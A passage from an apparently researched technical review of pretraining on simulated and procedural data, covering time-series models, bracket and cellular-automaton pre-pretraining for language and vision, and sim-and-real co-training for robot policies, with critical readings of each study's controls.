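Bae and Cha conclude that structure determines the outcome when the input is rescaled. However, PatchTST normally processes one series at a time, so it has no direct access to correlations between series. Changing the number of sources also changes the individual series. The sources are smoothed noise and every other series is a nonlinear mixture, so with many sources, more of the training data is noise. KernelSynth, which draws every series independently and so has no structure between series to set, also caught up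 with TransferForge at 16,384 windows. The result therefore shows that the kind of series matters when data are limited, but provides little evidence about the effect of correlations between them.

### Changing only the normalization

The two tasks differ in far more than rescaling, so Bae and Cha also ran a test on the classification task alone. They made versions of one simulated dataset by stretching its large values by different amounts, which made the tails heavier but kept the order of the values in time. They pretrained PatchTST on each version twice, once rescaling every window as usual and once using a single scale for the whole dataset.

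With the usual rescaling, heavier tails had no effect beyond the variation between seeds. With a single scale, accuracy fell steadily as the tails got heavier, and the gap between the best and worst versions was 5.3 times wider. The network and the simulated series were the same in both cases, so Bae and Cha conclude that input processing determines whether the shape of the distribution matters.

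A small example shows what the rescaling removes. Take these three windows of five values:

| Window | Original values | After rescaling | Average of z⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2 | 3.25 |
| B | 110, 110, 110, 110, 160 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2 | 3.25 |
| C | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.4, −0.7, 0, 0.7, 1.4 | 1.70 |

B is A multiplied by 10 with 100 added, so rescaling makes them identical. It removes their level and spread but keeps the lone spike, and C still looks different. Skewness and kurtosis are averages of powers of z, so rescaling a window can't change them.

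Bae and Cha make the same point. They measured an excess kurtosis of about 7 to 49 after rescaling, so PatchTST did receive very different shapes but was insensitive to them. The rescaling therefore can't have worked by hiding each window's shape. It removed each window's level and spread, which the single scale preserved. With a single scale, the spike in B is ten times as tall as the spike in A. Stretching the large values widens such differences because only some windows contain extreme values. The fall in accuracy may therefore be due to inconsistent scale and have little to do with shape. Bae and Cha acknowledge that the test can't separate the two, and they leave to future work the necessary control, which would restore each window's scale while keeping its shape fixed.

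The effect was also smaller and less regular on other data. On real economic series, the range widened 2.9 times, and moderately heavier tails slightly improved accuracy. On KernelSynth series, the range doubled, but only from 0.004 to 0.009, which is close to the variation between seeds. These ratios look large partly because they divide by a range that is mostly noise.

In the reverse test, adding rescaling to the calcium task reduced accuracy to chance because it removed the heights of the spikes, which carry the information about direction. Rescaling can protect a network from a simulator's wrong levels only if the task doesn't depend on levels.

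Results from the forecasting model Chronos provide some evidence that the shape of the distribution matters. The model's error rose steadily as the tails of its training data got heavier, by about seven times the variation between seeds, though skewing the values to the right reduced the error. This result may be specific to Chronos, because it divides each series by its average absolute value and then sorts the values into evenly spaced bins, so a few huge values can squeeze all the others into a handful of bins.

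### CauKer and MantisV2

In *CauKer*, Xie, Feofanov and colleagues (2025) at Huawei provide more extensive evidence on simulated pretraining for classification. Their generator, also called CauKer, combines the kind used for forecasting with the kind used for tables. It draws a few series from Gaussian processes, adds trends, levels or sudden jumps, and passes them through a random causal graph that mixes and distorts them. The researchers pretrained two networks, Mantis and the larger MOMENT, on 100,000 series from each of several generators. They then froze the networks, trained a conventional classifier on their features and averaged the accuracy over 128 UCR datasets.

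| Generator | Mantis | MOMENT |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph without patterns in time | 73.49% | 59.23% |
| KernelSynth | 77.70% | 69.31% |
| KernelSynth with trends and levels | 78.20% | 72.56% |
| CauKer | 78.31% | 74.24% |

Patterns in time made the largest difference, as the structure hypothesis predicts. Trends and levels also helped, especially for MOMENT. The causal graph added little for Mantis. In another comparison, Xie and colleagues report 78.55% accuracy for CauKer with 100,000 series, so its 0.11-point lead in the table could easily be chance.

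The original Mantis scored 78.66% when trained on 1.89 million real series, almost the same as with 100,000 simulated ones. The real series even included the training portions of the UCR datasets. *MantisV2* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removed those portions and used 100,000 series of each kind, which made the comparison fairer. Accuracy was 78.81% with simulated data and 78.29% with real. The two papers share several authors, so neither independently confirms the other, but neither depends on Bae and Cha's experiments.

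They also complicate the claim about normalization. Mantis rescales each series, but it still gets information about level and spread because it receives the original mean and standard deviation of 32 stretches of the series as separate inputs. Feofanov and colleagues report that these inputs improve its accuracy. Yet when Xie and colleagues made CauKer's causal graphs and Gaussian processes more complex, accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 78.5%, even though a measure of how much the spread varies within a series rose from 145 to over 10 million. A network can apparently use information about scale even if the simulated data don't match the real scales. This may be because Mantis encodes the means and standard deviations in a way designed for values of very different sizes.

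### Brain waves

Bae and Cha predict that the shape of the distribution will matter less for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG values are close to normally distributed, with an excess kurtosis of about 0.1, and networks usually rescale them. In *Leveraging Generic Time Series Foundation Models for EEG Classification* (2025), Gnassounou, Moakher and colleagues had already taken a Mantis model pretrained on simulated data from CauKer and fine-tuned it on EEG, without adjusting the simulated data to look like brain waves.

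On seven sleep datasets with a completed from-scratch control, pretraining on simulated data raised the score for identifying sleep stages by 0.1 to 3.4 points out of 100. Mantis pretrained on real series, few of them EEG, did better than the version pretrained on simulated data on six of eight sleep datasets, mostly by less than a point. Performance dropped a lot when the pretrained network was frozen, so the simulated data provided a useful starting point, but the features it produced needed further training. These results fit the prediction but don't test it, because Gnassounou and colleagues didn't vary the distribution of the simulated values.

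## Text and images: pretraining on abstract patterns

CauKer's simulated series and brain waves are both series of numbers over time, even though they don't resemble each other. Researchers have also pretrained language and image models on sequences of brackets, which share no content with real text or images. If this pretraining helps, it must have supplied either some structure or just better starting weights.

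Zero-shot use is rarely meaningful here, because a network trained on brackets has no words in its vocabulary. Researchers usually discard its output layer and its embeddings, the table that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. They then train the rest on ordinary text, which takes the place of fine-tuning. The control is a network trained from scratch on the same text. Since people already call training on text "pretraining", many researchers call the earlier stage "pre-pretraining".

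### Brackets and cellular automata

A Dyck language contains every sequence in which all brackets close and all pairs nest properly. With three types of bracket, one such sequence is

( [ ] { } )

Suppose a network has read the first four symbols. The square pair is complete, but the round and curly brackets are still open. The next symbol can open a new pair, but if it closes one, it must be }, because the curly bracket opened last. To predict well, the network must keep track of the open brackets in order, however far back they are. A variant called Shuffle Dyck drops the nesting rule, so ) would also be allowed.

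A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once under the same rule. A cell's next value depends only on the current values of that cell and its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) give each sequence its own rule, a network with random, untrained weights.

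Their grids have 12 rows and 12 columns, with a digit from 0 to 9 in every cell. They cut each grid into two-by-two blocks and give each of the 10,000 possible blocks its own token. The invented example below uses a grid of two rows and four columns and a simple rule, in which each cell copies the cell to its left and the first column copies the last. The number of a block is its top-left digit, plus 10 times the top-right, 100 times the bottom-left and 1,000 times the bottom-right.

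| Step | Top row | Bottom row | Left block | Right block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 7 | 3 | 7000 |
| 1 | 0 3 0 0 | 7 0 0 0 | 730 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 3 0 | 0 7 0 0 | 7000 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 3 | 0 0 7 0 | 0 | 730 |

The language model's input is 3, 7000, 730, 0, 7000, 3, 0, 730, with markers between the grids. To predict the last two numbers, it has to work out the rule from the earlier numbers, much as a table model draws conclusions from the answered rows. Many random rules produce grids that freeze or repeat, so Lee and colleagues compress every sequence with the program gzip and keep only those that are still more than half their original size afterwards.

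### The Set task and the weight statistics

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky pretrained networks on music and artificial languages in 2020. In 2023 they used artificial languages to study which built-in tendencies help a network learn a human language. The idea behind such work is that human sentences, like this training data, contain nested and long-range dependencies, so a network might learn to handle these before it learns any words.

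Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, tested how simple the invented data could be. They pretrained a network with 60 million weights on various artificial tasks, then fine-tuned it on six real ones, including summarising news and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction. They measured each starting point by its share of the benefit of pretraining on real text:

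share = (score − score from random weights) / (score after real text − score from random weights)

The best existing artificial task, a set of symbol puzzles based on three kinds of logical reasoning, achieved 67%. A task called Set, which involves copying a sequence without its repeats (so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b"), achieved 65%. Brackets achieved 49% and plain copying 46%, so the nesting meant to imitate language added very little.

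Next, they measured the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix in a pretrained network. They gave a new network random weights with the same means and standard deviations, then fine-tuned it. It still achieved 39% of the benefit, about three-fifths of what the Set task achieved.

This makes it harder to attribute the benefit to learned structure, because redrawing the weights destroys whatever procedure the network had for finding repeated symbols. Only the typical size of the weights in each part of the network survives, and an engineer could set that by hand without pretraining.

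Wu and colleagues tried this with one number, the factor by which the network rescales its signals before each attention layer. This factor normally starts at 1.0, but in the pretrained networks it had fallen below 0.4 in most layers. Starting it at 0.2 raised the summarisation score from 18.9 to 28.2, compared with 35.8 after pretraining on real text. Averaged over all six tasks, a lower starting value gave 21% of the benefit of pretraining on real text. Attention compares two positions by multiplying their signals, so a factor of 0.2 on both makes the comparison scores 25 times smaller. The network then spreads its attention more evenly at first, which may make early training easier.

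The rest of the Set task's benefit may come from structure, or from a better choice of starting sizes that nobody tried. The experiment can't separate the two. It does show that the artificial data were less efficient than real text, because 10,000 steps on Wikipedia achieved 77%, more than the logic puzzles did in 30,000 steps.

### Automata before text

Lee and colleagues pretrained language models of 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million automaton tokens, then trained them on billions of tokens of web text, mathematics or code. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

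The table gives the results for the 1.6-billion-weight model, averaged over four seeds. The last two columns show results with the automata replaced by the same number of tokens of brackets or of C4, a collection of web text.

| Target | From scratch | Automata first | Brackets first | C4 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (OpenWebText) | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Mathematics (OpenWebMath) | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
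| Code (CodeParrot) | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

Perplexity fell by 4% to 6%, and the models reached the control's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, counting the automaton tokens. The abstract reports improvements of "up to 6%", but the body reports 8.6% for the best 400-million-weight model. The gains look smaller when measured by loss, which fell by only about 2% on web text.

One control model was pretrained on 1.6 billion tokens of real educational text, almost ten times as much data, and kept its embeddings. Pretraining on automata still gave 5% lower perplexity. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network learns shallow word patterns first, so early training on text teaches it little about long-range dependencies, whereas with automata it must infer a rule for each one.

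But the comparison probably put real text at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues trained the control in two stages, as they did with the automata. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) later found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that restarting the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) between two stages of text raised the final loss. A control trained on all its text in one unbroken run would have made the comparison fairer.

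The gains on reasoning tests depended on the number of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the share solved in one attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. Both gains over the from-scratch control were statistically significant, but the difference from bracket pretraining was not. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell from 15.4% to 15.0% with one. On the programming test HumanEval, no gain over the control was statistically significant.

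Lee and colleagues also repeated the weight-statistics test and got a very different result from the 2022 one. Their 400-million-weight model had a perplexity of 17.83 when trained from scratch, 16.32 after pretraining on automata, and 17.77 when they copied only the statistics of the pretrained weights. Copying the statistics therefore gave about 4% of the gain from automata pretraining. The results may differ partly because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on small datasets straight away, while these models trained on billions of tokens, enough to correct many poor starting scales.

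### Scrambled brackets

A stronger test of structure is to scramble the pretraining data and see if the benefit disappears. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, did this with tiny two-layer networks. In one task, the network is given 30 pairs of symbols and must name the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was 11% for networks trained from scratch, 98% after pretraining on brackets of four types, and 10% after pretraining on the same kind of data with the symbols shuffled. Shuffling doesn't change how often each symbol appears, so the benefit must have come from the order of the brackets.

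The same brackets harmed other skills, which is negative transfer in the strict sense. Accuracy fell from 83% to 56% at sorting numbers and from 76% to 36% at adding numbers written backwards. Transfer is evidently quite specific, since a structure that helps with one task can hinder another.

Jiang and colleagues then pretrained larger models on simple operations such as Set, sorting, and merging two lists. After pretraining on 2.1 million generated tokens, a small language model reached the control's loss with 55% of the web text, a sample-efficiency gain of 1.8. The gain was 1.5 for code, and 1.2 for mathematics with 10.4 million generated tokens. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, this pretraining lowered the perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3. More generated data often didn't help. For Set and merging, transfer was best when the network had learned the artificial task moderately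 well, and it got worse with further training.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Researchers test which kind accounts for the benefit of pretraining by resetting one kind to random weights afterward and keeping the other.

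Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most, on both web text and code. Keeping the pretrained feed-forward layers made results on web text worse. The transferable skills are plausibly in the attention layers, because the automata and text both require a model to find relevant earlier tokens and continue a pattern.

Networks trained on automata also had 22 times as many induction heads as untrained networks. These are parts of attention layers that find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. About 1% of heads in the untrained networks met the threshold for counting as induction heads, so roughly a fifth did in the trained ones. Text training also produces induction heads, so this comparison shows only that networks trained on automata have them earlier.

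Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result for ordinary language. Keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best on web text and Wikipedia, keeping only the attention layers worked best on pure code, and keeping everything worked best on code with comments and on mathematics problems written in words. Lee and colleagues used different networks and different artificial data, with sequences many times longer. Attention layers may learn more from long grids than from short lists, but nobody has tested the two kinds of data in the same network.

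### How complex the patterns should be

The best automata also depended on the target. Lee and colleagues sorted the sequences by how far gzip could compress them. The best sequences for web text stayed above 50% of their original size, while the best for code shrank to 30–40%.

The targets also differ in how much they compress. Code compresses to about 32% of its size because it repeats names, keywords and layouts, while web text and mathematics compress only to 60–70%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the generated data should match that of the target, and they report that complex automata also work better for mathematics. On this account, tracking simple, regular patterns exactly helps a model predict code, while following less predictable patterns helps it predict prose.

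Another of their experiments fits this less well. When the automata had only two possible values per cell, the language model kept improving as the amount of data grew, but with 10 or 15 values the gains levelled off. Automata with more values produce less compressible sequences, so compressibility evidently leaves out something important about the rules.

A side experiment mapped the tokens of real text onto automaton tokens to allow a kind of zero-shot test. Training on automata alone at first slightly improved the model's predictions of text, then made them worse. Some of what a model learns early from automata seems to apply to text too, which may be why a short first stage is enough.

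### Failed replications

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) describes a test of bracket pretraining in English and five other European languages, with the same amounts of data in each. Stern and colleagues report that the test reproduced an earlier gain under the original conditions, but that the gain was inconsistent across languages, model sizes and ways of splitting text into tokens.

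Stern and colleagues tried to reproduce the automaton result. With a 400-million-weight model and about 9 billion tokens of web text, they found that automaton pretraining reduced perplexity by 5.4%, close to the published figures. The embeddings started as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the other weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. When they used 0.02 for the embeddings too, the perplexity of the control, which was trained from scratch, improved by 9.0%, more than the gain from automaton pretraining. With the same change, the pretrained model was no better than the control.

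This revives the objection from 2022, since the apparent benefit of pretraining depended on a poorly chosen starting scale. The weight-statistics test of Lee and colleagues probably couldn't detect the problem, because they replaced the pretrained embeddings with newly initialized ones. The pretrained model and the control therefore had the same badly scaled embeddings, and pretraining on automata may have made the other layers work better with that scale. Stern and colleagues didn't retune the amount of automaton data after changing the scale, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out a smaller gain from pretraining.

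A second experiment used a model with 336 million weights and the best settings found for each method. Pretraining on either brackets or automata still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, roughly as much language as a person may learn from. The gain disappeared at 1 billion tokens. Simulated time series similarly helped with short histories and lost their advantage as the histories grew.

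In both experiments, the pretrained models used more computation than their controls because they trained on the generated data in addition to the text. Stern and colleagues also compared models given equal computation, and in those comparisons the generated data never lowered the loss on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, training on the same text several times was a better use of computation than training on brackets or automata. The same was true for an 881-million-weight model trained on 50 billion tokens.

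One possible reason is forgetting. When the models kept a shared vocabulary so that they could still be tested on the generated data, they began to lose accuracy on it as soon as text training started. Mixing generated data into every batch prevented this but didn't significantly improve how well the models predicted text. As with the water-tunnel networks, losing accuracy on the source data doesn't prove that nothing useful survived.

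### Tests on larger models

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with models of 500 million to 7 billion weights. The researchers used Shuffle Dyck for most runs and measured the average score on ten tests, such as reading comprehension and science questions. After 21 billion tokens of text, the average gain was 0.8 points at 500 million weights, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. A control with an extra stage of ordinary text gained almost nothing.

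The benefit lasted through longer training. On one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, the pretrained 3-billion-weight model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while its control scored 62.0 after 84 billion. For the 7-billion-weight model, the average gain was 0.6 points.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' results don't directly contradict those of Stern and colleagues, who measured mainly the loss on text and trained no model above 881 million weights. But Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the starting scale of the weights fixed, and their text control also had an optimizer restart between its two stages. They ran most settings only once, and the spreads they report are between checkpoints of the same run. Nobody has yet shown that the gains at 3 billion weights would remain with a better-tuned control.

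They also tested what models learn from the brackets. If nesting transferred to grammar, the models should have become better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The models improved in 9 of 12 settings, but the improvement was larger than the variation between checkpoints in only one. They improved more reliably at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, where their errors fell in all 12 settings, and clearly in seven. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that training on brackets teaches a model to retrieve things from far back in its input. In terms of the structure hypothesis, a relation between distant positions carried over, but one more general than grammatical nesting.

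The Set task is hard to fit into this account. It performed very well in 2022 and was among the best tasks for Jiang and colleagues, but here it lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that Set requires only a record of which symbols have appeared, not finding where they appeared. Yet in Jiang and colleagues' symbol-pair task, which requires this kind of retrieval, a network that kept only the attention layers from Set pretraining was 89% accurate, compared with only 19% when all the layers were kept. Set pretraining can therefore teach retrieval, but the feed-forward layers it produces may interfere.

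The amount of data is another possible cause. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion generated tokens, hundreds of times as many as Jiang and colleagues needed. Too much training on Set had reduced transfer in the smaller models.

### Fractals, noise and brackets for images

Image researchers had worked with abstract data for years. In 2020, Kataoka and colleagues pretrained networks on computer-generated fractals, shapes that repeat their pattern at smaller scales. The following year, Baradad and colleagues used structured noise. These images share some statistical properties with photographs, such as similar patterns at different scales, but unlike rendered driving scenes, they contain no recognisable objects. Jiang and colleagues cite a later study in which networks pretrained on many distorted versions of a single fractal performed as well after fine-tuning as networks pretrained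 on real photographs.

In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained vision transformers on sequences of brackets instead of images. A vision transformer normally cuts a photograph into patches and handles them as a sequence. For the warm-up, they skipped the layer that processes patches and fed in brackets of 64 types, each represented by a fixed random list of numbers. They hid half of the closing brackets and trained the network to fill them in. Then they discarded the bracket inputs and trained the whole network on photographs.

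The same five researchers also wrote *Procedural Pretraining*, so the two papers aren't independent. The table shows accuracy on two standard photograph collections, ImageNet-1K and the smaller CIFAR-100. For the "mimetic" weights, a formula gives the attention layers a pattern commonly found in trained transformers, without using any pretraining data.

| Starting point | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
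|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 77.49% | 68.52% |
| Fractals | 78.06% | 64.61% |
| Mimetic weights | 78.68% | 70.72% |
| Brackets | 79.21% | 71.98% |

The brackets took up 1% of the training examples and raised accuracy on ImageNet-1K by 1.7 points. When the brackets replaced some of the photographs instead, the network matched the control's accuracy with 28% fewer image examples. These examples include repeats, since the control processed about 385 million examples and ImageNet-1K has only about 1.3 million training photographs. The saving is therefore in training time, not in the number of photographs to collect.

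The comparison is somewhat unfair to fractals, because fractal pretraining normally uses far more images than Shinnick and colleagues used. They also reset the patch-embedding layer, which may have learned something useful from the fractals.

Scrambling the brackets reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 67.22%, below the result from random weights, so their order mattered here too. Pretraining on sequences followed by an exact copy of themselves did even worse, at 66.44%. But the mimetic weights gave about two-thirds of the brackets' gain on both collections without pretraining, so much of the benefit may still come from better starting weights, which a formula can provide.

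When Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 69.51%. About 29% of the benefit of pretraining remained, though they describe nearly all of it as lost. This is a smaller share than Wu and colleagues had found for language, but a larger one than Lee and colleagues had found.

Most of the benefit came from the last third of the network. Keeping only the final four pretrained layers gave 71.66%, almost as much as keeping all twelve, while keeping only the first four gave 68.91%. Pretraining on photographs usually helps most through the early layers, which learn general visual features such as edges. Brackets have no such features, so it makes sense that pretraining on them helped mostly through the later layers.

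The advantage shrank when the networks had more real data. After full training on ImageNet-1K and fine-tuning on five smaller datasets, the networks pretrained on brackets led those that started from random weights by only 0.1 to 1.7 points. On one of these datasets, Tiny-ImageNet, the network pretrained on fractals did best.

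## Robots and driving: training on simulated and real data together

Unlike an image classifier's answer, a robot's action affects the next input it receives. A small mistake can therefore take the robot to a position missing from its training data, where a larger mistake is more likely. If a robot has a 1% chance of straying from familiar positions at each step, and never recovers once it does, its chance of still being on course after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

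Many robots learn by imitation. The policy receives camera images and the robot's position, and learns to output the action that a demonstrator took in the same situation. Collecting real demonstrations is slow because a person has to steer the robot through each one, so roboticists add simulated ones.

Simulated demonstrations can differ from real ones in appearance, physics and actions. Lighting, colours and camera positions don't quite match, the same push moves an object differently, and a planning program often produces the simulated actions while a person produces the real ones. Differences in appearance shift the inputs, while differences in physics and actions change which output is right for a given input.

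### Pushing a block across a table

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied all three gaps on a single task at MIT. A robot arm holding a vertical rod must push a T-shaped block into a marked position. The policy receives images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and outputs the next few positions of the rod. It is a Diffusion Policy, a network that generates a sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps.

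A person steered the real robot through 10, 50 or 150 demonstrations, and a planner produced 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. Training minimised a weighted loss,

L = α · L_real + (1 − α) · L_sim

where L_real and L_sim are the errors on the two kinds of demonstration. In practice, the program draws each training example from the real data with probability α. If it simply pooled 10 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, α would be 0.005 and the real data would hardly count. The table shows successes in 20 attempts on the real robot.

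| Real demonstrations | Real data only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |
| 150 | 20 | no gain |

The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of adding simulated data because it shows the best of several mixtures. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture beat training on real data alone, so the choice of mixture doesn't explain the improvement. With 150, the policy trained on real data alone already scored 20 out of 20, so the test couldn't show an improvement. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would also get that score about one time in eight.

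Success fell abruptly as the share of real data approached zero. Larger simulated datasets either improved success or left it unchanged, and they made the exact value of α matter less.

Mixing also beat pretraining on simulated data and then fine-tuning on real data. In the water-tunnel experiments, training on one kind of data after the other usually did better than mixing. The difference may be partly because Rautela and colleagues tried only equal weights, while Wei and colleagues tried several values of α. The amount of real data may also matter. Ten demonstrations leave out most positions of the block, so if a policy forgets its simulated training during fine-tuning, the real data can replace little of it.

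### Why more simulation stops helping

For tests that would take too long on a real robot, Wei and colleagues used a second simulator as a stand-in for reality. It had different lighting and more complete physics, and a person supplied its demonstrations. The first simulator's planner assumes that the block stops as soon as the rod stops pushing, while the second simulator models momentum. They tested each policy 200 times. Mixing data from the two simulators still helped when there were 150 demonstrations from the second.

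They also increased the number of simulated demonstrations to 4,000. Success rose at first and then levelled off, and only more target data raised the ceiling. The error in the predicted actions on new target demonstrations roughly followed

action error ∝ N_sim^(−0.285) · N_target^(−0.587)

where N_sim and N_target are the numbers of demonstrations. According to this fit, doubling the simulated data reduces the error by 18%, while doubling the target data reduces it by 33%. An engineer would need about four times as much simulated data to match one doubling of target data, which could still be a bargain if simulation is nearly free. The formula has no floor, unlike the scaling law proposed by Mikami and colleagues, but the measured error did seem to flatten slightly at the largest simulated sets.

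The levelling off may occur because simulated demonstrations mainly fill gaps in the real ones, and once those gaps are filled, more simulation adds little. For each action that a trained policy took on the real robot, Wei and colleagues looked up the most similar training examples. Most were real, even though the simulated demonstrations outnumbered the real ones ten to one. Simulated examples were closest mainly at positions that the real demonstrations had missed. Similarity doesn't prove that an example caused an action, but this account would also explain why the policies with only 10 real demonstrations never became reliable, since they had too few examples of how to push under real physics.

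### The harm from perfect rendering

Using the stand-in, Wei and colleagues could close one gap at a time. The policy did 15.5% better when they gave the first simulator the target's physics, but slightly worse when they instead made its images match the target's exactly.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let o be an observation and a an action. A policy that fits the mixed data perfectly chooses its actions from

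p(a | o) = w(o) · p_real(a | o) + (1 − w(o)) · p_sim(a | o)

w(o) = α · p_real(o) / (α · p_real(o) + (1 − α) · p_sim(o))

where w(o) is the chance that an observation like o came from the real data. If simulated images never look like real ones, w is 1 for every real image and the policy uses only real actions. If the images match perfectly, w equals α everywhere. With α = 0.25, the policy would then choose the simulated action three times out of four, even where real physics calls for a different push.

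Actual policies don't fit their data this exactly. They also generalise between similar images, which is how simulated data can help. But three further results support the explanation. Adding a source label to each example restored the lost performance. When the two simulators had the same physics, matching the images helped, as one would normally expect. And in policies trained for the real robot, a simple classifier could identify an image's source from the network's internal signals. It was 100% accurate on the image features and 74% to 93% accurate at the last layer, where guessing would give 50%, so the networks had kept this information almost to the point of choosing an action.

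Wei and colleagues found only a small loss from perfect rendering, and they measured it on one task in simulation. The label is the more useful finding for an engineer because it takes almost no effort to add, and on the real robot one sets it to "real". Exaggerating the label's effect when the policy chose its actions did not improve on ordinary mixing.

### Should simulated data look real?

Many projects try to make simulated and real data indistinguishable, either by improving the graphics or by training the network to compute the same features for both. *HyperSim* (2026), a framework for robot manipulation, describes co-training itself as encouraging features that don't vary between simulation and reality. The classifier results are evidence against a strict version of this idea, since those policies still distinguished between the two sources. But features can be partly shared and still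 reveal their source. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) examines both feature alignment and the ability to tell the sources apart.

Forcing the features to match is risky when the right actions differ between simulation and reality, because it removes the information a policy needs to choose between them. It is safer when the simulator's physics is accurate or hardly matters to the task. Graphics still matter. In the pushing study, larger errors in colour and camera position generally reduced success, although less than errors in physics or in the task itself. Engineers with limited time should probably improve the physics first, accept imperfect images and label the source of every example.

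The label can't rescue a policy trained without any real data, because the policy has never received an example marked "real".

### Loosely matched simulators

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested mixing on a wider range of tasks, three with a robot arm in a kitchen and three with a humanoid at a table. They had 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. One simulated dataset was matched to the real tasks, with the same goals and kinds of object, without copying them exactly. The other was a general collection of kitchen or tabletop tasks made before the real tasks were chosen. The table shows success rates on the real robots, with averages calculated from the six rows.

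| Task | Real only | Real and matched | Real and general | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44% | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% | 53% | 72% |
| Arm: close a door | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Humanoid: move a milk carton | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Humanoid: pour a ball into a bowl | 65% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
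| Average | 45.3% | 81.5% | 73.5% | 83.2% |

The paper gives averages of 81.1% and 76.8% for the middle two columns. Its headline gain of 38% is the 37.9-percentage-point difference between the first and last columns. Much of that gain comes from the door task, and without it the gain is 27.4 points. Every kind of simulated data still helped on every task.

However, the control used fewer human demonstrations. For each arm task, people also gave 100 demonstrations in the matched simulator, and a program cut these up and recombined them into 10,000. The experiment doesn't show how well the policy would have done if those people had spent the same time demonstrating on the real robot.

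For moving the cup, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, drawing 99% of the training examples from simulation worked best. At higher shares, the success rate fell from 95% to as low as 60%. Leaving the simulated camera in its default position, instead of roughly matching it to the real one, lowered success from 95% to 70% on this task and from 67% to 56% on the counter-to-sink task.

Simulated data helped most where the real demonstrations had gaps. Maddukuri and colleagues removed every real demonstration that started with the object in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots with objects there. Adding matched simulated data raised success from 43% to 100% for the humanoid and from 11% to 28% for the arm. This fits the coverage explanation from the pushing study. On a harder task with several containers and unfamiliar objects, mixing in simulated data still helped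 with 400 real demonstrations, so when simulation stops helping depends heavily on the task.

For *RoboMIND 2.0*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) built close digital copies of their real scenes. They released 20,000 simulated recordings alongside 310,000 real ones from six types of two-armed robot, and report that training on a mix of the two consistently improved performance on real robots.

### Predicting how objects will move

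Real data from other places can be a harder baseline for simulated pretraining to beat than no pretraining. In *PointWorld*, Huang, Chao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how every visible point in a scene will move during the next second, given the planned movement of the robot's gripper. Their simulated data came from household scenes, and their real data came from many laboratories, one of which they held out as the target. The table gives the average error, in centimetres, for moving points in that laboratory.

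| Pretraining data | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Real, other laboratories | 3.05 | 2.71 |
| Simulated | 5.31 | 2.99 |
| Both | 3.00 | 2.72 |

A network trained from scratch on data from the target laboratory had an error of 2.93. Simulated pretraining did much worse than this zero-shot and about as well after fine-tuning. It saved training time, because fine-tuning took only a twentieth of the usual number of updates. Adding simulated data to the real data made almost no difference, perhaps because the real data already covered so many scenes.

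Huang and colleagues also write that transfer from real to simulated data worked better than the reverse, and suggest that the greater variety of real scenes is the reason. Their results hardly support this. On simulated scenes, without fine-tuning, the network trained on real data had 17 times the error of one trained on simulated data (14.60 cm against 0.87 cm). On real scenes, the network trained on simulated data had only 1.8 times the error of one trained on real data (5.58 cm against 3.15 cm). After fine-tuning, the two directions were about equal, with errors 23% and 20% above those of networks trained from the start on the kind of data they were tested on.

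### Zero-shot control

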